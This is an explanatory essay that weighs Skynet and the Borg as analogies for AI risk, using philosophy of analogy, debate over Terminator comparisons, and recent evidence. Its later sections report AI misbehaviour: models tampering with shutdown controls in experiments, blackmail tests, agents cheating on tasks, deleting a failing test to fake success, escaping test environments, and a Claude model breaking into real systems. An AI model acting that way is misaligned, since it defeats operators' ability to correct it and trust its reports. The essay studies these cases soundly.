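# Skynet and the Borg as analogies for the future of AI

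## What Skynet and the Borg are, and how to test an analogy

Skynet and the Borg are fictional adversaries that people often invoke when they discuss the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Skynet is the military computer in the *Terminator* films, a series that James Cameron began in 1984. It turns on the people who built it and starts a nuclear war. The Borg, who first appeared in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, are a civilisation of part-machine beings who think as one mind and absorb other peoples into it. In ordinary speech, "Skynet" has come to mean a computer system that escapes its makers' control, and "the Borg" an irresistible force that absorbs individuals. The Borg's catchphrase is "resistance is futile".

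Someone with Skynet in mind will look for a single machine, a date on which it becomes dangerous and a switch that somebody should reach in time, while someone thinking of the Borg will worry about the connections among many minds, none of which matters much alone. Skynet is also the best-known picture of an AI takeover, in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive power over the world. Its story also includes a loss of control, a separate event in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not those systems rule anything. The two events are easy to confuse because on screen the loss of control turns into a takeover almost at once.

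### Skynet

The fullest account of Skynet's origin is in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), which Cameron directed and wrote with William Wisher. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film, two Terminators, killer robots that pass for human, arrive in the present from a war between people and machines in 2029. One has been sent to kill John Connor, a boy who will grow up to lead the human side, and the other to protect him. The protector tells John's mother, Sarah, how the war began. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) reprints this exchange, which contains most of what people mean by "Skynet", for university teachers to use in class.

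Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne Systems, designs a revolutionary microprocessor. Within three years Cyberdyne is the largest supplier of military computers. Its computers go into every stealth bomber, and the bombers then fly without crews and "with a perfect operational record". The Skynet Funding Bill passes, and Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997. "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense," the Terminator explains. Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet launches its missiles at Russia. When John asks why, since the Russians are now friends, the Terminator answers that the Russian counter-attack will kill Skynet's enemies at home.

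The rest of the film is about prevention. Filmsite's *Terminator 2*, a detailed plot summary, puts the coming death toll at three billion and follows Sarah as she sets out to kill Dyson, cannot do it in front of his family, and wins him over instead. Dyson's chip derives from the wreck of the first film's Terminator, so Skynet's creation depends on a few parts in one company's vault. Dyson dies blowing up the laboratory, and the friendly Terminator has itself lowered into molten steel so that nobody can use the last chip. This remedy suits a danger with a single source. It proves insufficient in a later film, *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), where Skynet never comes into being but a different AI, named Legion and built for cyberwarfare, turns on humanity instead.

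In the Skynet plot, people hand authority to an AI system that learns rapidly, resists shutdown, is hostile to humans, and acts alone. A comparison can involve any of these five features without the others.

People give Skynet command of the missiles after the bombers have performed well. Burton and colleagues ask students whether deploying Skynet was rational, given that record. They also list the people involved in such a project, including clients with vague specifications, engineers, testers, and the politicians who decide how to operate the system. Because so many people contribute, they find it unclear who would be morally and legally responsible.

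The film is vague about Skynet's learning. The Terminator's speech gives only a rate and a time of night, and attributes the rest to "self-awareness". Burton and colleagues ask what this self-awareness could be, and whether some other new ability would have frightened the operators just as much. Their question matters for the third feature because the operators' fear sets off the crisis. They try to shut Skynet down, and it resists in response.

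The films disagree about why Skynet attacks humans. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future reports that Skynet saw all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided to exterminate them "in a microsecond". In *Terminator 2* (1991), the war follows an attempt to unplug Skynet, and mass death is a means of getting rid of the people trying to shut it down. A system could fight its operators without hating anyone if it had a goal that a shutdown would frustrate. But Skynet also hunts the survivors for decades afterwards, which requires a further motive that the films never really explain.

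Skynet also acts alone. It has no rival AI to check it and no partner it must persuade, and the only machines on the human side are ones that the resistance has reprogrammed. In the film, all five features occur together, and each leads to the next. Outside the film, a system can have some of them without the others. An air-defence computer might have a great deal of authority but learn nothing, and a program might resist being switched off but control no weapons.

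### The Borg

In "Q Who", the 1989 episode that introduces the Borg, a nearly omnipotent being flings the starship *Enterprise* across the galaxy to show its captain, Jean-Luc Picard, that his crew is not ready for what lives there. They meet a cube-shaped ship that they can neither fight nor outrun, and Picard has to beg for rescue. Those aboard, called drones, are part flesh and part machine. They belong to a hive mind, a group of bodies or programs that think and act as one, which the Borg call the Collective. The Collective seeks perfection through "assimilation", which means seizing technology and people and turning the people into drones. The Borg do this by surgery in the early stories and by injecting microscopic machines in the later ones.

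In the two-part story "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), the Borg capture and assimilate Picard. The Collective gains everything he knows about his own fleet's strengths and strategies, and a single cube destroys that fleet. His crew recapture him, learn through him how to destroy the cube, and reverse his assimilation.

Nobody built the Borg as a tool, and they contain living people, so strictly speaking they are not an AI. The analogy instead draws on their form of organisation, which has four features.

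Shared memory is the trait that defeats Picard's fleet. It also makes the Borg hard to shoot, because once a weapon has brought down a drone or two, the others adjust their shields to it. Uniform thought goes further. People can draw on the same library and still disagree, but drones share the same thoughts and address outsiders in one voice. In a later episode, "I, Borg", the *Enterprise* crew rescue a young drone whose link to the Collective has broken, and he begins to develop a sense of independence. So in this fiction the uniformity depends on the connection. Common goals are a looser bond than shared memory or uniform thought, because minds with the same purpose may know different things and argue about methods. Finally, membership in the Collective is forced.

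Other writers have imagined linked minds without the Borg's uniformity or force. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, surveys group minds in science fiction and finds many that depend on variety. In Theodore Sturgeon's *More than Human* (1953), children with different gifts serve as the head, arms and voice of one larger being, which is stronger because they differ. In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, dog-like aliens form small packs with one mind each, and a pack that loses a member loses much of its power. In other novels, telepaths can block unwanted connections. *Star Trek*'s writers chose to make the Borg uniform and to have them link minds by force. Anyone who compares a real network to the Borg also implies uniformity and force, usually without arguing for either.

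### One centre or a network

Neither fiction is consistent about where power lies. In the first *Terminator* film, the human resistance wins its war by destroying Skynet's defence grid, and in the second, blowing up one laboratory appears to save the world. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), John Connor, now grown, and Kate Brewster, a general's daughter, fight their way to a mountain base to destroy Skynet's core. According to the Terminator Wiki's *Terminator 3* page, they instead find an old fallout shelter for important officials, where Kate's father has sent them to survive. Skynet has no core because it is software running on thousands of computers around the world, and the nuclear attack goes ahead. In the spin-off comic *The Terminator: Tempest*, the resistance does destroy Skynet's master control, but the machine complexes fight on and, without a leader, cannot surrender.

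The Borg moved the other way, from having no visible chain of command to having a queen, who first appeared in the 1996 film *Star Trek: First Contact*. In the film she speaks as the Collective's voice rather than its ruler ("I am the Collective"), but in the later series *Star Trek: Voyager* she gives it orders and once overrides it. Screenwriters Brannon Braga and Ronald D. Moore have defended her as a dramatic necessity, because they first wrote the film with only drones and found that the main characters needed someone to deal with. That justifies her place in the story but gives no reason to expect a queen in a real network.

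Matthews opens with the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson's account of ant colonies, in which no overseer has a plan for the whole colony and order arises from the separate responses of individual ants. Matthews also discusses fictional hives that are controlled by commands, including Justina Robson's story "Dreadnought", in which a networked army of dead soldiers needs one living mind to direct it.

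Much of the confusion arises because "centre" can refer to where the machinery is or to how many independent decision-makers there are. The Skynet of the third film has no physical centre, yet its thousands of computers fight one war with one purpose, and no part of it can veto the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. That decision-maker could be a world government or an AI system, and its hardware could be anywhere. In a multipolar outcome, by contrast, several AI systems, companies or states hold power and none can overrule the rest. A victorious Skynet is a singleton in every version of the story, whether or not it has a central core. The Collective decides as one inside its own borders, but it shares its galaxy with powers that it has failed to absorb, so the world of *Star Trek* is multipolar.

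Arguments about which outcome real AI is heading for need evidence from outside the fiction. But the fiction does make clear that we should ask whether a network's parts can refuse one another.

### How an argument by analogy works

In an analogy, people reason from something familiar, the source, to understand something else, the target. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of a plumbing system as the source and an electric circuit as the target. Here the source is a film or a television series, and the target is real AI.

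*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements look alike. So the Borg can still be a model for software even though they are partly flesh, and a humanoid robot with red eyes is not evidence of another Skynet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the usual form of an argument from analogy. The source and target are alike in some known ways, and the source has a further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The similarities never guarantee the conclusion. For example, in 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and thought it "not unreasonable" that they too might have inhabitants.

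The philosopher Mary Hesse, in a book of 1966, arranged such arguments in two columns. For Skynet the table might look like this:

| Source: Skynet in *Terminator 2* | Target: a real AI system |
|---|---|
| Officials give it authority over weapons | Officials give it authority over weapons |
| It learns fast | It learns fast |
| It fights its operators when they try to switch it off | It may do the same |

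Hesse called the likenesses across each row horizontal relations. Her vertical relations are the links within each column that are supposed to make the last row follow from the rows above. She required these links to be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense", with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. She also required that the target not turn out to lack any essential property of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, and on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

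Paul Bartha's later version (2010) is less strict about causes and has two conditions. The source must show a clear connection between the known likenesses and the further feature, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. The connection may be causal, but a mathematical proof or a strong correlation is also enough. This allows for analogies in which no causal link is known. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning as well. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, and he called for an experiment.

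Neither philosopher judges an analogy just by counting similarities, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold works against life, so the case for life is weaker for today's Mars, even though the resemblance is closer.

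Fiction adds a difficulty that Reid and Franklin did not face, since they could examine the Earth and laboratory electricity. In *Terminator 2*, fast learning leads to revolt because Cameron and Wisher wrote it that way, not because anyone observed the connection. Treating an invented story as an observation means relying on fictional evidence, and this remains a mistake however many similarities the film and a real system share. Support for the causal link has to come from the target, through experiments on AI systems, incidents, or an argument that doesn't depend on the film. The story may contain such an argument. One example is the argument that a machine with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, which anyone can assess without reference to Skynet.

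The encyclopedia distinguishes between using an analogy to show that an idea has some degree of probability and using one to show that it deserves investigation. A film can at most help with the second. Even then, a misleading analogy can become entrenched, and researchers guided by it may produce data that fit it.

### Putting real AI to the test

Testing either analogy also requires describing real AI systems in their own terms. Most of the AI systems that people now compare with Skynet or the Borg run on a model, which is made up of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet; later stages shape how it behaves. Because weights are data, a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and copies with the same weights have the same dispositions. An agent is an AI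 system that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using software tools such as a web browser. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, which does not require hatred or self-awareness. Skynet is an extreme case. A milder one would be a programming agent that deletes a failing test in order to report success.

For any comparison between such systems and the two fictions, three questions follow from Hesse and Bartha:

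1. Which feature does the comparison match? "It's like Skynet" may refer to any of five things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.
2. Does the same cause produce that feature in reality? If something else produces it, predictions and remedies borrowed from the story will probably fail.
3. What does the image leave out? Screenwriters drop whatever the plot has no use for, and the omission may be the critical difference.

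Burton and colleagues cite the stock-market "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015 as less apocalyptic cases of out-of-control AI. High-speed trading programs reacted to unusual conditions and set off feedback loops that cost billions of dollars. The crashes resemble the Skynet story in that people had handed decisions to fast machines with little or no understanding of what was at stake. But Skynet attacks on purpose, whereas the feedback behind the crashes required no hostile intent. The damage arose from the interaction between automated trades and the market around them. The image of one machine at war with its operators leaves that interaction out, so an investigator who expected Skynet would have looked for a rogue program instead.

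Copies of one AI model think alike, as Borg drones do, but for a different reason. The link between the drones makes them alike, and the young drone in "I, Borg" starts to become himself once it breaks. Cutting every connection between copies of a model would still leave them alike, because they have the same weights.

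## Is AI risk like The Terminator?

Many of the people who worry most about AI dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*. In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias discussed *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked Kelsey Piper, who writes about AI risk, whether the danger it shows was real. Piper replied that AI risk doesn't look much like the film. Piper thought the film had done some damage, because people who picture robots that loathe humanity find the whole subject ridiculous. Piper preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris.

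In a 2022 post, "AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not", the pseudonymous blogger skluug argued that the comparison is accurate. The post reduced the case for concern to two claims, that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. The same two claims make Skynet a plausible villain. When an expert denies the likeness and then describes machines that might kill everyone, listeners are left wondering whether they have misunderstood or the expert is hiding something. skluug also thought the denial wasted an opportunity. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with political support for asteroid defence, although he doubts that this success can be repeated for other risks.

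Critics of the film usually complain that its AI hates people. The writer Sam Harris said this in a 2018 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody serious expects computers to turn spiteful for no reason. skluug replied that in the scripts, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat or because they try to unplug it. skluug suspected that the critics were remembering *The Matrix*, whose AI villain calls humanity a plague. skluug is right about how Skynet's war begins, though not about the long hunt for survivors.

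Yglesias agreed with skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), an essay in his newsletter *Slow Boring*. He wrote that the part that matters happens offscreen, when a system ordered to deal with threats concludes that humanity is a threat, though most viewers remember Arnold Schwarzenegger fighting. The films irritate AI researchers who see no danger, and he took this as a sign that the films are useful to people who do. This inference is weak, because a misleading film would also irritate those researchers.

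Yglesias makes a better point about policy. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor believes that destroying one research programme will save the world. Yglesias thinks this would fail in reality because the American, Russian and Chinese militaries compete and none will stop unilaterally, so somebody has to work out how to build such a system safely. He credits *Terminator 3* with showing that the sabotage only delayed Skynet. On this reading, the story of a single all-powerful machine begins with competition among several powers.

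Commenters on skluug's post objected that the films place the danger in androids, a point the post had ignored. Viewers who take the films as a guide will fear armed robots, when the risk comes from an intelligence that could act through any computer. They will also expect a war that people can fight and win. In a follow-up, skluug conceded that this omission was the post's worst gap. skluug also softened the first post's charge that people who deny the likeness to avoid sounding crazy are being "fundamentally dishonest", because likeness is partly subjective and a busy official may hear only the first sentence of a pitch. But skluug still preferred the film to Philip Morris as an analogy, because people can at least picture a robot army, even if it is an unlikely route to an AI takeover. Experiments could test which comparison persuades people to take the subject seriously.

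Some of the disagreement also comes from loose reading. The Vox journalist Dylan Matthews argued that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the film, citing two scenarios by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Matthews thought the AI systems in the second scenario would seek influence through persuasion. Christiano replied that by influence he also meant control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

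### Why a film is not evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky makes an objection that applies to any film. His first premise is that a good story has different requirements from a good forecast.

The second premise is that each detail added to a story makes it more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one each time and cannot write that the hero carries a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. If a story has ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. A short label such as "the *Terminator* scenario" makes it easy to overlook how many assumptions the story contains.

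Yudkowsky's third premise is that most of the work in answering an open question goes into finding the few answers worth considering. He measures this work in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely candidates. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates at the start, 98 bits of evidence leave four, and two more bits leave one. Someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped the evidence needed to show that this scenario is worth considering.

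The remaining premises are about psychology. One is that a film influences which questions people ask. They ask who will win the war between humans and machines, and neglect to ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have. Another is that viewers reason from the film as if it were a historical case, even though they don't believe it. Yudkowsky observes that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, yet people object that building a very smart AI "led to nuclear war" in *The Terminator*, as though the war had happened on another planet. His other example is the Borg. When people hear about brain-computer interfaces, they expect cold, heavy-footed drones, a stereotype based on no observations.

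Nick Bostrom had described a related problem in 2002 under the name "good-story bias". Writers choose events that make good stories, and humanity's sudden extinction, without warning or successor, makes a poor one. If people's sense of what is plausible comes partly from films, television and novels, dramatic scenarios will feel familiar and dull ones far-fetched, whatever their real probabilities. Bostrom proposed shifting some belief from dramatic scenarios to dull ones. He did not conclude that people should worry less overall, and the correction might even raise the estimate of total extinction risk, because it adds weight to disasters that nobody films. It makes a long war that humans win, as in the Skynet story, seem less likely, but it gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

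Both arguments succeed against anyone who uses the film as evidence. They are weaker against skluug, whose two claims leave out the dates, the time travel and the androids, and who never uses the film to prove them. But Yudkowsky's point about framing applies to skluug too, because an illustration can direct people's attention even when nobody mistakes it for evidence.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner partly defends the comparison. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, an essay written during the public alarm of 2023, he points out that very few new technologies in human history have threatened to end the world. People judge by whatever examples come to mind, so when real ones are scarce they turn to fictional ones. Experts do this too. The investor Ian Hogarth drew on *Jurassic Park* when he warned about AI in the *Financial Times*. Drezner's only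 surprise is that people don't bring up *The Terminator* more often.

This explains the habit but doesn't show that the habit leads to true beliefs. Drezner himself names a better comparison, "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. That research at least has a record people can examine.

Drezner was replying to the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had divided the AI safety community into people with concerns about biased content and people who "saw Terminator too many times". Green's joke implies an argument that many sceptics make, that the scenario deserves no belief because it comes from a film. But an observation is evidence for or against a claim only if its likelihood depends on whether the claim is true. Cameron could have made *The Terminator* in 1984 whether or not real AI would one day turn on its makers, so the film is not evidence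 either way. Similarly, Jules Verne's 1865 novel about sending men to the Moon was no reason to believe in the Apollo programme or to doubt it. Evidence about Skynet's five features has to come from real systems.

### Authority and rapid learning

The first feature is that people hand over authority. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents do significant engineering work inside AI companies. Where results are easy to check, they complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The companies presumably handed over this work because the agents had a good record, as Skynet's bombers did. But they have handed over mostly code and research, and they did so through many small decisions rather than a single one like the Skynet Funding Bill.

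Real AI is improving rapidly, as Skynet does, but through a different mechanism. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. Skynet teaches itself in the 25 days between going online and becoming self-aware. A released model generally keeps the same weights, and progress comes when its developer trains a successor. Developers can therefore slow down. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

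The difference would shrink if AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for that kind of automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

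### Resistance to shutdown

Skynet's third feature may be explained by "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same few intermediate goals useful. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) gave early versions. Suppose an agent's only goal is to sort a company's invoices. If someone switches it off halfway, the rest will probably stay unsorted. An agent trying to cure a disease or win at chess has the same problem, so most goals give an agent some reason to keep running and to gather money, computing power and other resources. An agent could therefore act as Skynet does without being self-aware, fearing death or having any feelings about the person at the switch, including Skynet's supposed hatred.

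A simple inequality shows how much the argument establishes. Give the goal a value of 1. Let *p* be the agent's chance of reaching it while running and *r* the chance that the goal comes about after a shutdown. Let *q* be the chance that resistance succeeds, and *c* everything that the agent counts against resisting. Then it has reason to resist when

*q*(*p* − *r*) > *c*.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that *p* is greater than *r* for most goals. It does not cover *c*, which could be large in an agent that also cares about obeying its operators.

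In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will probably pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Predictions of an AI takeover depend on the third claim, but the usual argument supports the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

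In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the argument mathematically, with theorems meant to show that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping one's options open. Thorstad argues that these theorems also fail to establish the catastrophic claim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that, for shutdown in particular, the theoretical argument needs substantial extra assumptions and the experimental one much more evidence.

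*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cites tests by the group Palisade in which models from several companies resisted shutdown at quite different rates, with xAI's Grok 4 the most resistant. The differences suggest that particular training choices matter, because the rates should have been more alike if the behaviour followed from having goals at all. In what is probably the most careful test, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (*Instrumental Choices*, 2026) gave ten models seven ordinary computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, a cost-control system is about to end a training run that the agent has to preserve. The agent can save its work and request an extension, or it can tamper with the shutdown controls.

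The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, whereas telling a model that success was critical had no comparable effect. Not every shortcut involved a shutdown, and the researchers do not assume that the ones that did resulted from strategic planning. They also note that follow-up work traced much of the sabotage in earlier shutdown tests to ambiguous instructions. Experiments in which models resorted to blackmail have a different weakness, which is that their settings were openly fictional. So current agents sometimes act against instructions as the theory predicts, but rarely, and mostly when they have no permitted way to finish the job.

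### Hostility and acting alone

Skynet's hatred of humans is the least supported part of the analogy, and even the gravest warnings about AI don't depend on it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. It argues that such an AI would very probably pursue goals and that those goals would very probably be wrong.

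The crux is how wrong an AI's values are. Thorstad points out that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would threaten no one. He argues that catastrophic misalignment is less likely in systems that understand human morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model understood the question, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. For that reason, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues scored what their agents did to the files and settings rather than relying on the agents' stated reasoning.

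Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried about future ones.

AI has already caused harm without hostility. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Unlike Skynet, which knows whom it is attacking, Claude had been given false information about its situation. A search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

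The incidents of 2026 also fit badly with the idea of a machine that acts alone. skluug had called *The Terminator* a fairly faithful picture of the sudden takeover by a single system that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had warned about. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's events, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They described swarms of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks, argued, put pressure on one another and appointed leaders. They regard this as confirming their fears. It may, but somebody watching only for a single rogue system could miss a group whose members each do a small part.

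### How high the risk is now

Anthropic has published several estimates of the risk that misalignment in its own models leads to catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The company still rated it very low in February 2026 but raised the rating to low in August, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

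Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that their known misalignment should do little harm. It also argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that if some exists anyway, safeguards are at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests less informative.

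METR published an outside review of this argument on 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not independently check its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much better access for its November review of the risks from automated research, including extensive non-public data, so its agreement there that the risk was low carries more weight.

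Even with full access, reviewers would have no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says it has no settled method for this.

Anthropic rates the risk from its models as low, which is far from a Skynet scenario. The rating rests partly on the models being poor at acting covertly, and of the reasons behind the rating, this is the most likely to stop being true. Anthropic warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models are scaled up. If they do, the risk will rise unless alignment and monitoring also improve.

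### Sceptics who fear other harms

Some critics accept much of this evidence but still think the film makes people worry about the wrong things. A 2024 review of *The Terminator* in the magazine *Reason* argued that the film's murderous machines leave people more frightened of AI than they should be. The review also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining that every article about the company in its early days used the same *Terminator* photograph.

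Glyn Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling agents "rogue" treats software as a rebellious person and obscures other important issues. Moody acknowledges three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions. One of the obscured issues may be the developer's motives, which readers could overlook if they focus on the agents' motives. In one of Moody's examples, OpenAI seems to have known for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki, and to have told nobody.

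The word has spread anyway. Three weeks after Moody's article, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had actually observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

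In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Gus Skorburg (2026) thinks that an AI takeover is unlikely for now because today's agents, though impressive, are too unreliable to carry one out. Skorburg contrasts them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which became dependable by starting within strict boundaries on the wide, sunny roads of suburban Phoenix. Companies instead released language-model agents to everyone at once, when the agents were far more capable than dependable. Skorburg expects that gap to close eventually, mostly because people will rebuild their work around what AI can do, and worries more about this rebuilding than about any rebellion. *Terminator 2* offers little help in thinking about it, because the film never mentions what happens to the bomber crews after Cyberdyne's computers replace them.

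## WarGames, Mission: Impossible and control of nuclear launch

In *WarGames* (1983), released a year before *The Terminator*, the Pentagon gives a computer the job of launching nuclear missiles after many silo officers fail to turn their launch keys in a surprise drill. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game. Screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, show Soviet missiles that don't exist. The computer then tries to launch real American missiles by itself.

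In the plot of WarGames, an outsider could break into the system, commanders could believe a false warning, and a machine could launch missiles without their approval. Of these three dangers, only the risk of a break-in led to a presidential directive.

### Reagan's question

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory*. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks, Reagan put down his index cards and described the plot. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Vessey had got the answer from Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National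 Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham later drafted National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

Kaplan is the source for the exchange with Vessey. He wrote in the *New York Times* that he had interviewed participants and used documents from the Reagan Library (Kaplan (2016) gives the same account in shorter form). Other records support parts of his account. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), kept by White House staff, lists the screening and a Wednesday meeting with congressional leaders. A White House memo (1983) lists sixteen members of Congress at that meeting, the same number Kaplan gives. But the Los Angeles Times (1991) placed the retelling two days after the screening, in front of several Democratic congressmen. Reagan mentioned neither the film nor his question in his *Diary Entry*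 (1983) for that Wednesday. He did sometimes write about films there, and in an October entry that year he said that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed".

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that Nancy Reagan spoke first when the film ended, asking whether it could really happen. Weinberg took her to mean a computer malfunction that nearly starts a war, whereas in Kaplan's account the president asked about intruders. The government worked on computer security, which would address intruders but do little about a malfunction.

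### What was already under way

People inside the government had worried about intruders for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1967 that anyone who broke into one part of a network could get into the rest. Around 1980, the screenwriters of *WarGames* asked Ware whether their plot was possible. Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software, told them that officers who wanted to work from home on weekends left a line open. By then the NSA was also setting up a Computer Security Center.

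The directive also had bureaucratic origins. A CIA official's note of 7 September 1983, attached to an early draft (*National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983)), describes a small working group convened to rewrite President Carter's 1977 order on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the Camp David screening, and worked from an NSA draft. The official remarked that adding computers significantly changed the order's scope, and did not mention a film. There was also a real break-in that summer, when young hackers from Milwaukee got into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The following April, a House subcommittee separately urged new federal guidance on computer security, according to GAO, Congress's auditors.

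The dates fit Kaplan's account, and Reagan's interest may well explain why computers entered the revision when they did. But the government would probably have included them before long anyway. The film's main contribution was to bring Ware's warning to someone who could order an answer. Vessey's staff then made proper use of the story by taking the question it raised to Latham, who had worked at the NSA and knew how to break into real communications systems.

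The directive's final text, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), put the NSA's director in charge of security standards for government systems that handled sensitive information. It also directed agencies to encourage private companies to protect their own systems. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to giving a spy agency that much authority over civilian computers, and Congress passed a law removing it. The White House replaced the directive in 1990. Legislators showed clips from *WarGames* at hearings on the first federal anti-hacking laws, so the film's effect on Congress is easier to document than its effect on the directive.

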